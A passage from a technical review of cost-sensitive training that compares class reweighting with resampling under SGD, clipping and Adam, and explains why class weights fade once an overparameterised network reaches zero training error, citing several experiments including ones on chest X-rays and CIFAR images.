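Near θ = 1, an example from the common group has zero gradient, so it does not move θ. A rare example has a gradient of 6(θ − 1), so a step of size 0.5 overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, successive rare examples move θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. At −2.2, only common examples have a gradient, and each one moves θ 22 percent of the remaining distance to −1, so θ never returns to the region around 1. With resampling, 60 percent of the steps use a rare example, and each of these halves the distance to θ = 1.

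In this example, reweighting is unstable at the global minimum when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the weight, or 0.33. The limit for resampling is 2. In simulations, An and colleagues found resampling more stable than reweighting at step sizes of 0.4 and above. At step sizes just over 0.33, reweighting moves away from the minimum too slowly for the instability to be visible in a short run.

### Noise when the steps are small

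A smaller step size removes this instability, but An and colleagues argue that reweighting is still unreliable. Their second example replaces the parabolas with V shapes, |θ + 1| − 1 and |θ − 1| − 1, so the gradients do not shrink near the minima and the noise persists there. Each group's loss also has a very slight slope on the other group's side, which lets θ cross from one side to the other.

With small steps, SGD behaves approximately like a particle that moves downhill under random shocks. In the long run, the probability density at a point with loss V is proportional to

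(1/σ²) exp(−2V/(ησ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient there. With resampling, σ² is 0.24 on both sides, so the minimum with the lower loss is the likelier resting place. With reweighting, it is 3.24 around the right minimum and only 0.018 around the wrong one. The strong noise drives θ out of the right minimum, and the weak noise lets it settle in the wrong one. In a simulation that started at θ = 0.9 with a step size of 0.12, the reweighted run moved to −1 and the resampled run stayed near 1.

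The proof that reweighting favours the inferior minimum requires

f₂/f₁ ≤ (a₂/a₁) √(V(−1)/V(1)).

Here the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 1.22. When the weights in these losses come from costs, the condition simplifies to requiring that the ratio of high-cost to low-cost cases is no greater than the cost ratio. This is nearly always true, even for balanced classes with modest weights.

This result describes only the very long run, so it does not rule out using class weights with SGD. The time SGD takes to escape the right minimum grows roughly in proportion to exp(0.37/η), where η is the step size. This factor is about 22 at a step size of 0.12 and about 10¹⁶ at 0.01, so with small enough steps a run that starts near the right minimum stays there. In the simulations, too, resampling lost its advantage at step sizes below 0.12.

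The argument also assumes that the noise persists at the minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that in linear networks the noise along a pattern vanishes once the network has fully learned it, unless the labels are noisy. The argument is therefore most relevant when the classes overlap, for example when ill and healthy patients have similar X-rays.

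### Experiments on real data

An and colleagues tested both methods on data from a bank's marketing campaign, in which 4,640 clients subscribed to a deposit and 36,548 did not. The goal was to give both classes equal influence. They resampled by drawing extra copies of the subscribers' records. They trained a three-layer network for five epochs with cross-entropy loss, Adam's default settings and batches of 100, and averaged the results of ten runs. The AUC in the table is the probability that the network ranks a random subscriber above a random non-subscriber.

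| | Training loss | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.322 | 0.928 |
| Reweighting | 0.283 | 0.931 |
| Resampling | 0.260 | 0.952 |

Resampling did best, but unstable steps may not be the reason. Balancing the classes by duplicating examples makes the dataset about 77 percent larger, so five epochs probably gave the resampled network many more updates. The experiment also used Adam, while the theory is about plain SGD.

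A second experiment, on predicting house prices, trained for 400 epochs, which makes a shortage of updates less likely. The mean squared error with resampling was 12 to 15 percent lower than with three versions of reweighting, and varied less between runs. However, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues in which both methods were competitive on common benchmarks with imbalanced classes or groups. Reweighting evidently often works, and the theory suggests it is most likely to fail with large weights, large steps and small batches.

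### Batch size and momentum

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples divides the noise term in the stability condition by B. In the two-minimum example, a batch of two is enough to lower the value at the global minimum from 1.30 to 0.90, which makes it stable. If group 2 instead represents the ill patients at 5 percent prevalence and a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the largest stable step sizes at their minimum, with weights that average 1, are:

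| Batch size | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.09 | 2.36 |
| 128 | 2.08 | 2.38 |
| Whole training set | 2.38 | 2.38 |

*Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) derives a limit on SGD's step size of at most 2B/Tr(H), where B is the batch size and Tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) describes how changes in curvature from batch to batch lower this limit. Class weights enlarge these changes, because a batch with a heavily weighted patient can have a far more curved loss than one without.

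Small batches often contain no ill patients. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) gives the probability of this as (1 − π)^B, where π is the share of rare examples and B is the batch size. At 5 percent prevalence, 44 percent of batches of 16 contain no ill patients, and at 1 percent prevalence, 85 percent contain none.

Momentum makes training with small batches less stable. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), when noise dominates, SGD with momentum β and step size η is about as stable as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β). At the common setting β = 0.9, this is ten times η, so the limit of 0.12 in the table would fall to about 0.012.

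### What gradient clipping does to the cost ratio

Engineers often prevent large steps with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen bound to that bound. Clipping mostly affects heavily weighted patients, so it can lower their effective weight. A clipped gradient can be biased even if the original gradient is not (*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, 2026).

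The bias from clipping can be large enough to reverse the decision. An example is the earlier network that ignores its input, at 5 percent prevalence and a cost ratio of 99 to 1, now trained with one patient per batch. If it predicts risk p for everybody, the gradient with respect to its constant is p for a healthy patient and −99(1 − p) for an ill one. Without clipping, the expected gradient is zero at p = 0.84, as before, and the classifier flags everybody. With a clipping bound of 1, an ill patient's gradient is −1 at any prediction below 0.99. The expected gradient is then zero where 0.95p = 0.05, at p = 0.053, and the classifier clears everybody. The unweighted loss would give p = 0.05, so clipping removes almost the whole effect of the weight. A bound of 10 gives p = 0.53, and any bound above 16 leaves p at 0.84.

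Some engineers set the bound at a quantile of the gradient lengths instead of a fixed number. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a case where the loss on most examples is smallest at x = 0 and the loss on a rare kind is smallest at −r. If the quantile equals the share of common examples, SGD started from a positive x can converge to 0, which is the optimum for the common examples alone.

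Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, show the same problem with a clipping bound that adapts during training. They estimate the mean of data with 60 percent of points around 0 and 40 percent around 1. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink and the bound shrinks with them, until each step is effectively a "majority vote". The estimate ends at 0 instead of the true mean of 0.4. Setting a minimum for the bound largely fixes this, and raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points in two image tests.

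Clipping each example's gradient separately does not balance the classes. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that gradients from the same class point in similar directions, so their sum still grows with the class's frequency after clipping. Clipping can therefore remove the effect of the class weights without removing the imbalance.

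The bias can disappear in large batches. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, prove this for models that can fit every training example, with batches of at least 72(ρ − 1) examples. ρ is an upper bound on the ratio of the mean squared length of single-example gradients to the squared length of the full gradient. Near the global minimum of the two-minimum example, ρ is 10 with reweighting, which gives a minimum batch size of 648, and 1.67 with resampling, which gives 48. If the classes overlap, some error remains, but it shrinks as the batch grows.

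### Adam and the scale of the weights

Dividing all the class weights by the same number preserves the cost ratio and, with SGD, shortens the steps, which can restore stability but slows training. It also makes gradients exceed a fixed clipping bound less often.

The overall scale of the weights hardly matters with Adam, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying all gradients by a constant factor leaves Adam's steps unchanged if clipping is inactive and the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor is negligible. The factor must also apply from the start, because quadrupling all the weights after 100 steps makes Adam's steps up to 1.93 times as long at first and still 12 percent longer 300 steps later.

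The ratio between the weights does matter. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trained a model with Adam on three data sources whose losses had very different scales. The model learned the source with the largest scale first and the one with the smallest last, the same order as with SGD. When a change to the loss removed the differences in scale, the model learned all three together in about ten steps.

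Adam can nevertheless distort the cost ratio slightly. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) study how Adam estimates the mean of data with two possible values. They prove that it converges to the true mean at every batch size only if the two values are equally common, even when the step size shrinks to zero. In one simulation, −1 occurs once for every ten occurrences of 0.1, so the rare large gradients should exactly balance the frequent small ones, much as with a class weight of 10. But a rare large gradient also increases Adam's divisor, which weakens that gradient's effect.

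This error is usually small. For strongly convex losses, Dereich and colleagues show that it is at most proportional to (1 − β₂)/B, where B is the batch size and β₂ sets how long past gradient sizes affect Adam's steps. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 32, this ratio is 1/640, and they expect ordinary SGD noise to exceed the error unless the step size is below about 1/400,000. The constant in the bound could be larger for extreme weights. They simulated pairs of values as unequal as 256 to 1, but with one example per batch and β₂ = 0.9, which makes the bound much looser than in ordinary training.

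The distortion is more serious if the software divides each batch's loss by the sum of its weights, because a batch without ill patients then counts as much as one with several. With 5 percent ill, a weight of 99 and batches of 16, the ill patients' average share of the loss drops from 84 to 50 percent, equivalent to a cost ratio of about 19 to 1. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem with weights computed separately for each batch, in which rare classes appear in so few batches that their total influence stays weak. Dividing each batch's loss by a fixed number avoids the distortion.

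### The costs of resampling

Resampling reduces the noise but adds no information about ill patients. Take a training set of 100,000 X-rays, 5,000 of which show pneumonia, and a cost ratio of 99 to 1. In 100,000 random draws weighted by cost, each pneumonia X-ray appears about 17 times on average, and about 84 percent of the healthy ones never appear. A network can memorise the repeated X-rays. If the engineer instead keeps every pneumonia X-ray and one in 99 healthy ones, training is fast but leaves out 94 percent of the data. Autor and colleagues list unused data, redundancy, added randomness and extra computation among the drawbacks of resampling. They see its advantage as the ability to express more complex preferences by drawing the same example repeatedly than a single weight can.

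Engineers can also combine the two methods. The weights then need the same kind of correction as for training data with a different mix of classes from the population, which *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) writes as

training weight = cost weight × (original class share / share after resampling).

If half the draws are ill patients after resampling, the weights become 99 × 0.05/0.5 = 9.9 for ill patients and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for healthy ones. Their ratio falls from 99 to about 5, and each pneumonia X-ray appears 10 times per 100,000 draws instead of 17.

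The best mixture depends on the gradients as well as the class shares. In *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization*, An and Ying (2021) made group 2's loss five times as steep in the V-shaped example, with both groups already present in their intended shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Unweighted SGD left the global minimum. SGD stayed at the minimum when they drew group 2 in 88 percent of steps with a weight of 0.68, and group 1 in the other 12 percent with a weight of 3.4. The general rule is to draw each example with probability proportional to the length of its gradient and divide its loss by that length, but recomputing these lengths at every step takes a lot of computation.

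It takes less computation to keep the class weights and fix the composition of the batches, as *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* proposes for rare values in regression. At 5 percent prevalence, every batch of 20 would contain exactly one ill patient. This removes the noise from varying numbers of ill patients without repeating or discarding X-rays. Differences between individual patients still cause noise, which the class weight magnifies.

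## Why the weights lose their effect when training error reaches zero

Weighted training can be stable and still produce a classifier that the costs barely affect. For a patient with true risk q and a class weight w on illness, the best prediction is wq/(wq + 1 − q). This depends on w when q is strictly between 0 and 1, but equals q for every w when q is 0 or 1. Each training patient has a single diagnosis, and an overparameterised network can fit each patient individually, so it can fit the training data as if every q were 0 or 1. The weights control the trade-off between the two kinds of error, and that trade-off disappears once the network makes no training errors.

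### A loss without a minimum

For a linear model on separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum because larger coefficients always lower it further. Gradient descent therefore makes the coefficients grow without limit. The decision boundary depends only on the ratios between the coefficients, which set the direction of the parameter vector, and this direction can converge even as the vector's length keeps growing.

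Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent approaches. With θ for the parameter vector and t for the number of steps, they proved that

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all separable datasets. The vector θ̂ is the shortest one that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. A case's margin here is its score, with the sign reversed for healthy patients, so a positive margin means a correct classification. The boundary that θ̂ describes lies as far as possible from the closest training cases, which is why it is called the maximum-margin classifier. This preference is an implicit bias, since nothing in the loss mentions margins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a long increase in the length of the vector during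 which its direction slowly rotates towards θ̂.

The weights lose their effect because of the tail of the loss, where a case with a large margin m contributes roughly e^(−m) to the gradient. A case with a margin of 20 therefore contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with a margin of 10. As all the margins grow, the cases closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and they alone determine the final direction.

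A class weight multiplies a case's contribution by a constant, and

99 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6)).

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as moving the case 4.6 units closer to the boundary. This shift is large when the margins are around 5, but it becomes very small as they grow to around 500. In the formula for θ(t), the weights affect only ρ(t), which becomes negligible next to log t.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give an even simpler argument in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Weighting a patient by 99 is the same as putting 99 copies of that patient in the training data, and copies do not change which cases lie closest to the boundary. Resampling that only duplicates patients must therefore lose its effect in the same way. Deleting patients from the data is different because it can remove some of the closest cases.

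### Two patients with weights 99 and 1

The smallest example has one ill patient with a marker level of x = 1 and one healthy patient with x = −1. The score is ax + b, so the ill patient's margin is m₁ = a + b and the healthy patient's is m₀ = a − b. The cost-weighted loss is

99 log(1 + e^(−m₁)) + log(1 + e^(−m₀)).

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

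da/dt = 99/(1 + e^(m₁)) + 1/(1 + e^(m₀))
db/dt = 99/(1 + e^(m₁)) − 1/(1 + e^(m₀)),

where t is now the number of steps times the step size. Adding and subtracting these gives a separate equation for each margin:

dm₁/dt = 198/(1 + e^(m₁)) and dm₀/dt = 2/(1 + e^(m₀)).

If both parameters start at zero, the solutions satisfy

m₁ + e^(m₁) = 1 + 198t and m₀ + e^(m₀) = 1 + 2t.

Once the margins are large, m₁ is close to log(198t) and m₀ is close to log(2t). Both grow like log t, while their difference approaches log 99, or about 4.6.

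The boundary lies where the score is zero, at

x = −b/a = −(m₁ − m₀)/(m₁ + m₀).

The numerator approaches a constant while the denominator grows, so the boundary moves back toward zero, halfway between the patients, where unweighted training would have kept it from the start.

| Time | Ill patient's margin | Healthy patient's margin | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.3 | −0.30 |
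| 10,000 | 14.5 | 9.9 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 14.5 | −0.14 |
| 480,000,000 | 25.3 | 20.7 | −0.10 |

The weights initially push the boundary most of the way towards the healthy patient, so the classifier flags nearly everyone in between. The offset falls to 0.1 when 4.6/(2 log(2t) + 4.6) = 0.1, which gives log(2t) ≈ 20.7 and t ≈ 5 × 10⁸. The largest safe step size for this loss, 2/L, is about 0.04, so reaching that point would take about 12 billion steps.

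### Whether the limit comes too late to matter

Zhao and Thrampoulidis object that the maximum-margin limit appears very late, even in linear models, and that theorists can describe it explicitly only in limited settings. The two-patient example supports them on timing, since the boundary takes 12 billion steps to move from −0.14 to −0.10, which is more than any engineer would run.

The same table shows that the weights lose much of their effect long before the limit. The offset falls by more than half between times 1 and 100. The weights change a new patient's classification only if the patient's marker lies between the boundary and zero, so by time 100 they affect a much smaller group. This matters more when many new patients fall in that range.

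Training well past zero error is also common, partly because it can improve accuracy. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss, measured on held-out images, more than doubled while the error rate fell. As the parameters grow, every prediction becomes more confident, including the wrong ones, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training. A cost-weighted validation loss has the same weakness. If only the decisions matter, adding up the costs of the held-out errors is a more direct measure.

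### Cats and dogs at 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights lose their effect on neural networks within a realistic training time. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, including equal weights. They ran each weighting with nine random seeds, training for 1,000 epochs of SGD with a batch size of 16.

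Early in training, the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs varied with the weights. By the end, it had no clear relation to them, and all the networks had a test accuracy between 80 and 85 percent. Byrd and Lipton also took the majority vote of the nine networks for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82 percent of these votes gave an image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different seeds, the figure was 78 percent. For images from the other eight classes, such as ships and frogs, the two figures were 74 and 71 percent.

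The experiment shows that a 65,536-fold change in the relative weights had little lasting effect. It doesn't prove that the weighting matters less than the seed, because these two kinds of agreement are not quite comparable. The vote averages out the differences between seeds in the first figure but not in the second.

Such a classifier can have a very high expected cost. Suppose it misclassifies 17.5 percent of each class, and that missing a dog has a cost of 256 and missing a cat a cost of 1. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.175 × 256 + 0.5 × 0.175 × 1, or about 22.5 per image, compared with 0.5 for labeling every image a dog.

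If an image has only one possible label, as a picture of a cat arguably does, the ideal classifier ignores the weights, so their loss of effect would do no harm. Byrd and Lipton therefore tested a case where labels are uncertain, by flipping 5 percent of the training labels in each class. If future labels are equally noisy, every image has at least a 5 percent chance of carrying either label, so at weight ratios above 19 to 1 the ideal classifier would assign every image to the more heavily weighted class. The weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the flipped labels too.

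Other changes to the training gave mixed results:

| Change | Effect of the weights after long training |
|---|---|
| Adam instead of SGD | little or none |
| Dropout | little or none |
| L2 penalty of 0.001 | partly restored |
| Residual network with batch normalisation | still present |
| Residual network without batch normalisation | little or none |

Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, does not stop the parameters from growing, whereas an L2 penalty does. This fits the theory, since margins that stop growing leave the shift of 4.6 large enough to matter. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of hidden layers within each batch. Byrd and Lipton could not explain its effect, because the last layer's parameters still became large.

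If we add a penalty of (μ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss in the two-patient example and keep the class weights of 99 and 1, the boundary settles at −0.26 for μ = 0.001 and at −0.46 for μ = 0.1.

Removing training images from one class did make the networks favour the larger class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This supports the explanation that the predictions depend on the cases closest to the decision boundary, since removing images can change which cases those are but reweighting cannot.

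Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, using three seeds and 500 epochs. The weightings gave clearly different results at first, but by about epoch 230 the models classified half the test images as dogs under every weighting. L2 regularisation again restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. When Vo removed up to 15/16 of the images in one class, weighting no longer corrected the imbalance, even with L2 regularisation. L2 regularisation is therefore not a reliable fix when the more heavily weighted class is also rare.

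In both experiments, the weights lost their effect sooner than a linear model would suggest. Byrd and Lipton's networks took 625 steps of size 0.1 per epoch, so 1,000 epochs come to 62,500 time units. In the two-patient example, the same amount of training with weights of 1 and 1/256 would leave the boundary about a third of the way from the middle towards the patient with the smaller weight. The slow, logarithmic fading in the linear case is therefore not a safe guide to how long the weights will affect a network.

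### A language model

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used weights in powers of four and plain SGD without an L2 penalty. The final networks were 78 to 85 percent accurate, and the effect of the weights faded as it had for images. With the more extreme weights, though, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to stabilise.

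Engineers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. After a run that short, the weights would still have a substantial effect, but its size would depend on the number of epochs as well as on the costs.

BERT is small by current standards, so this test is limited evidence about today's language models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, loss weights affected larger models less than smaller ones. This suggests that the weights could also lose their effect on a larger language model if it trained long enough to fit its examples, but short fine-tuning runs may end well before then.

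### What the theory covers

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, set out to explain Byrd and Lipton's results. For linear models on separable data, they proved that the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where n is the number of cases, γ is the largest possible margin for a parameter vector of length 1, and M limits the weights to between 1/M and M. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights differ from each case's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary. In the two-patient example, both patients matter equally, so D is 0 for equal weights and 1.6 for weights of 99 and 1. Weights can thus speed up or slow down the approach, but they do not change its destination.

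If the classes overlap, the weights keep part of their effect permanently. Xu and colleagues show that in the directions of parameter space that the overlapping cases span, gradient descent converges to a finite minimum that depends on the weights. In the remaining directions, the parameters grow towards a maximum-margin solution that does not depend on them. An engineer can use this by freezing most of a network and retraining only the last layer on cases that this layer cannot separate. *Thumb on the Scale* studies this setting.

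For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues add a penalty λ‖θ‖^r to the weighted loss, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector and r is any fixed positive number. They prove that, for any bounded loss weights, the margin of the network that minimizes this penalized loss approaches the largest attainable margin as λ shrinks to zero. They calculate the margin after scaling the parameters to length 1, so that networks with different parameter lengths can be compared.

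This result has several limits:

- Multiplying all the parameters by a number c must multiply the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network satisfies this only if it has no bias terms, which most practical networks have.
- The output must vary smoothly with the parameters, but a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on or off.
- Training must at some point classify every example correctly.
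- The theorem describes the minimum of the penalised loss, and gradient descent may not find that minimum.

They also prove a version of the result for training that has not fully converged. If the penalised loss is at most twice its minimum, a suitable λ guarantees a margin of at least a certain fraction of the largest possible, but that fraction can be below a tenth. Even the full result does not establish that two networks will make the same decisions, because networks with the same smallest margin can classify new cases differently.

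Experiments offer some support for the general account. *Position* (2026) cites tests by Lyu and Li on handwritten digits and CIFAR images in which the normalised margin kept growing after the networks reached zero training error.

Other optimisers maximise different margins. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) cites earlier work on full-batch training, which found that sign descent maximises the margin relative to the largest single coefficient, and idealised Muon relative to the parameter matrix's largest singular value. These solutions depend on the positions of the training cases and not on their class weights, so switching optimiser does not restore the effect of the costs.

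With one example per batch and no momentum, such methods can approach a different solution from full-batch training, as Li and colleagues show on a dataset they construct. Class weights should have no effect in that setting, even at the first step, because each update uses only the direction of one example's gradient, and multiplying the gradient by 99 does not change its direction. Resampling would still work because it changes how often each class appears.

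### Zero training loss and bad classifiers

A network that fits every training example with large margins has a loss close to zero whatever the class weights. The cost-weighted loss therefore barely differs between such networks, even if their decisions on new patients have very different costs.

How different such networks can be is clear from the experiments of Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They first trained networks on copies of the training images with random labels and a few blanked-out pixels. They then trained the same networks on the original images with the correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the test accuracies were:

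| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Training accuracy was essentially 100 percent in every case. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as mirrored ones, repaired most of the damage from the bad starting point. Momentum and the L2 penalty each did the same. Combining any two of the three made the result almost independent of the starting point.

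With plain SGD, the networks moved from the bad start by only about 0.2 times the length of the final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD making just enough changes to fit the correct labels.

Pretraining on random labels is artificial, and ordinary training rarely starts from such a bad classifier. But the result conflicts with a simple extension of the linear theory, in which the final direction does not depend on the starting point. In networks, an early influence can persist after the training error reaches zero, at least for the 350 epochs of these runs. Class weights could conceivably have a similarly lasting effect, but nothing ensures that it would match the costs.

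### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy for the disappearance of the weights. They propose a loss that falls more slowly for large margins:

loss(m) = 1/(m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β,

where β is the margin at which the tail begins and α controls how fast it falls. Below β, the loss can follow a scaled cross-entropy or another decreasing curve that keeps the whole loss convex and smooth. For linear models on separable data, they prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises

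Σ w/m^α

over all parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every training case correctly. The weights w remain in this expression, so they have a permanent effect on the boundary.

With α = 1 and the two patients from before, this means minimising 99/m₁ + 1/m₀ while m₁² + m₀² stays fixed. At the minimum, m₁³ is 99 times m₀³, so the ill patient's margin is 99^(1/3) ≈ 4.6 times the healthy patient's. The boundary is then at −0.64 instead of returning to the middle. For general α the ratio is 99^(1/(α+2)). A larger α makes the tail fall faster and reduces the effect of the weights, and a very large α brings the boundary back close to the maximum-margin one.

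The cube root also helps to explain why Wang and colleagues recommend a weight near τ³ on the rare class instead of the usual τ, where τ is the ratio of common to rare training cases. They consider two classes in a high-dimensional space and a test set with equal numbers of each. They prove that, if the classes are far enough apart, a weight near τ³ makes the test error approach zero as the data and the dimension grow. Under the same assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth once the imbalance is severe enough.

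They kept training networks without regularisation after training accuracy reached 100 percent. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats, and the other was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the smallest of four groups had only 33 training pictures. The weighted heavy-tailed loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to the power of 1.5 in the cat and dog task and 2 in the hair colour task further improved results for the heavy-tailed loss but hardly changed them for cross-entropy. Stopping training early improved results for both losses.

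For a stated cost ratio, cubing the weights is risky. If patients with similar X-rays have different diagnoses and the network does not memorise them, the decision threshold depends on the loss's slopes at a score of zero, as in Scott's test. A convex, smooth version of the heavy-tailed loss with weights of 99 and 1 passes that test for a threshold of 0.01. Cubing the 99 raises that weight to 970,299 and lowers the threshold to about one in a million. The right exponent depends on how completely the network will fit its training data, which the engineer does not know in advance. Wang and colleagues tuned both the exponent and α on held-out data.

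### Changing margins instead of weights

Another approach requires the costly class to have a larger margin. The vector-scaling loss from *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) has the following form for two classes:

ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δm)),

where each class has its own values of ω, ι and Δ. Here ω is an ordinary class weight, ι adds a constant to the exponent, and Δ stretches the margin. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest parameter vector that satisfies

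m₁ ≥ 1/Δ₁ for ill patients and m₀ ≥ 1/Δ₀ for healthy ones.

Both ω and ι lose their effect because each only shifts the margin by a fixed amount. Δ keeps its effect because it changes how fast the loss's tail falls. With Δ₁ = 1/3 and Δ₀ = 1, the ill patient in the two-patient example gets three times the healthy patient's margin, and the boundary settles at −0.5.

On overlapping data, the same setting has the opposite effect, because stretching a score acts as a second class weight, in this case a weight of 1/3 on illness. With equal class weights, the classifier would flag a patient only if the risk exceeded 75 percent. Restoring a threshold of 1 percent would require a weight of 297 on illness. An engineer who adjusts Δ must therefore also adjust ω, in case the network does not separate the data.

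Wang and colleagues found the vector-scaling loss hard to tune. In their cat and dog test, it reached 58.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when they used settings from the range its inventors had published. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10 points, to about 2 points above that of the heavy-tailed loss. Discarding cats until the classes were equal in size was also a strong baseline.

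Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, compare three related methods. Write z(k) for the score of class k and y for the true class:

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Margin adjustment | loss = log Σ exp((z(k) − z(y))/δ(y)) |
| Class-dependent temperature | loss = log Σ exp(z(k)/δ(k) − z(y)/δ(y)) |
| Logit adjustment after training | train with cross-entropy, then subtract ι(k) from z(k) |

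The sums run over all classes. With two classes, margin adjustment corresponds to the stretching part of the vector-scaling loss, and class-dependent temperature does not affect the final boundary. With three or more classes, class-dependent temperature can leave training errors even on separable data.

Their model assumes that each class forms a cloud of points around its own centre, in a space with far more dimensions than there are training cases. If all the classes are equally distinct, with a signal strength of s, and the model has no constant term, the error of the maximum-margin classifier on a class with N cases is approximately

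Q(s√N / √(1 + N′/N)),

where N′ is the size of the other class and Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. For s = 1 and ten cases in each class, the error is 1.3 percent. If the other class grows to 1,000 cases, the error on the small class rises to 38 percent, because random variation among the 1,000 cases swamps the information from the ten. With the best margin adjustment, the error falls to 0.08 percent instead. The formula also explains why deleting examples of the common class can help a network trained with cross-entropy.

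No method was best in every case. Mor and Carmon prove that well-tuned logit adjustment does at least as well as margin adjustment when all classes are equally distinct. Margin adjustment can be better when the rare classes are more distinct than the common ones. Logit adjustment must be applied after training, because an offset inside the loss becomes negligible as the scores grow, just as a class weight does.

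Most of these predictions held on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data with a kernel classifier, a nonlinear method whose features stay fixed during training. The predictions held only partly when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. Class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment there but was more sensitive to its settings. Mor and Carmon's formula for tuning logit adjustment did slightly better than the standard one with ten classes and worse in the two tests with fewer classes.

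The tuning formulas are designed for low error on the worst class and do not include misclassification costs. They calculate margins from class sizes and signal strengths, so an engineer who starts with a cost ratio of 99 to 1 still has to find the corresponding δ by testing different values on data from held-out patients.

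## When training on the costs does worse than adding them afterwards

Autor and colleagues found in their experiments that weighted training did worse than ex-post weighting. In theory, weighted training looks safer, since it leads to the same decisions if the model can represent the true probabilities and can do better if it cannot. They call the reasoning behind this the "aligned learning premise", which is that training a model on a person's objective gives the best performance on that objective, because the objective then influences what the model learns.

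### X-rays and photographs at 99 to 1

One task was to identify the disease in a chest X-ray. Autor and colleagues used 91,324 X-rays, each with a single label, either one of 14 diseases or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, for 40 epochs with Adam and batches of 16. The other task was to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For this they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using SGD with momentum.

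In each experiment, one class had 99 times the weight of every other class. For the X-rays, this class was one of four diseases. For the pictures, it was the class the network classified least accurately (cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100), because performance on the other classes was already close to perfect.

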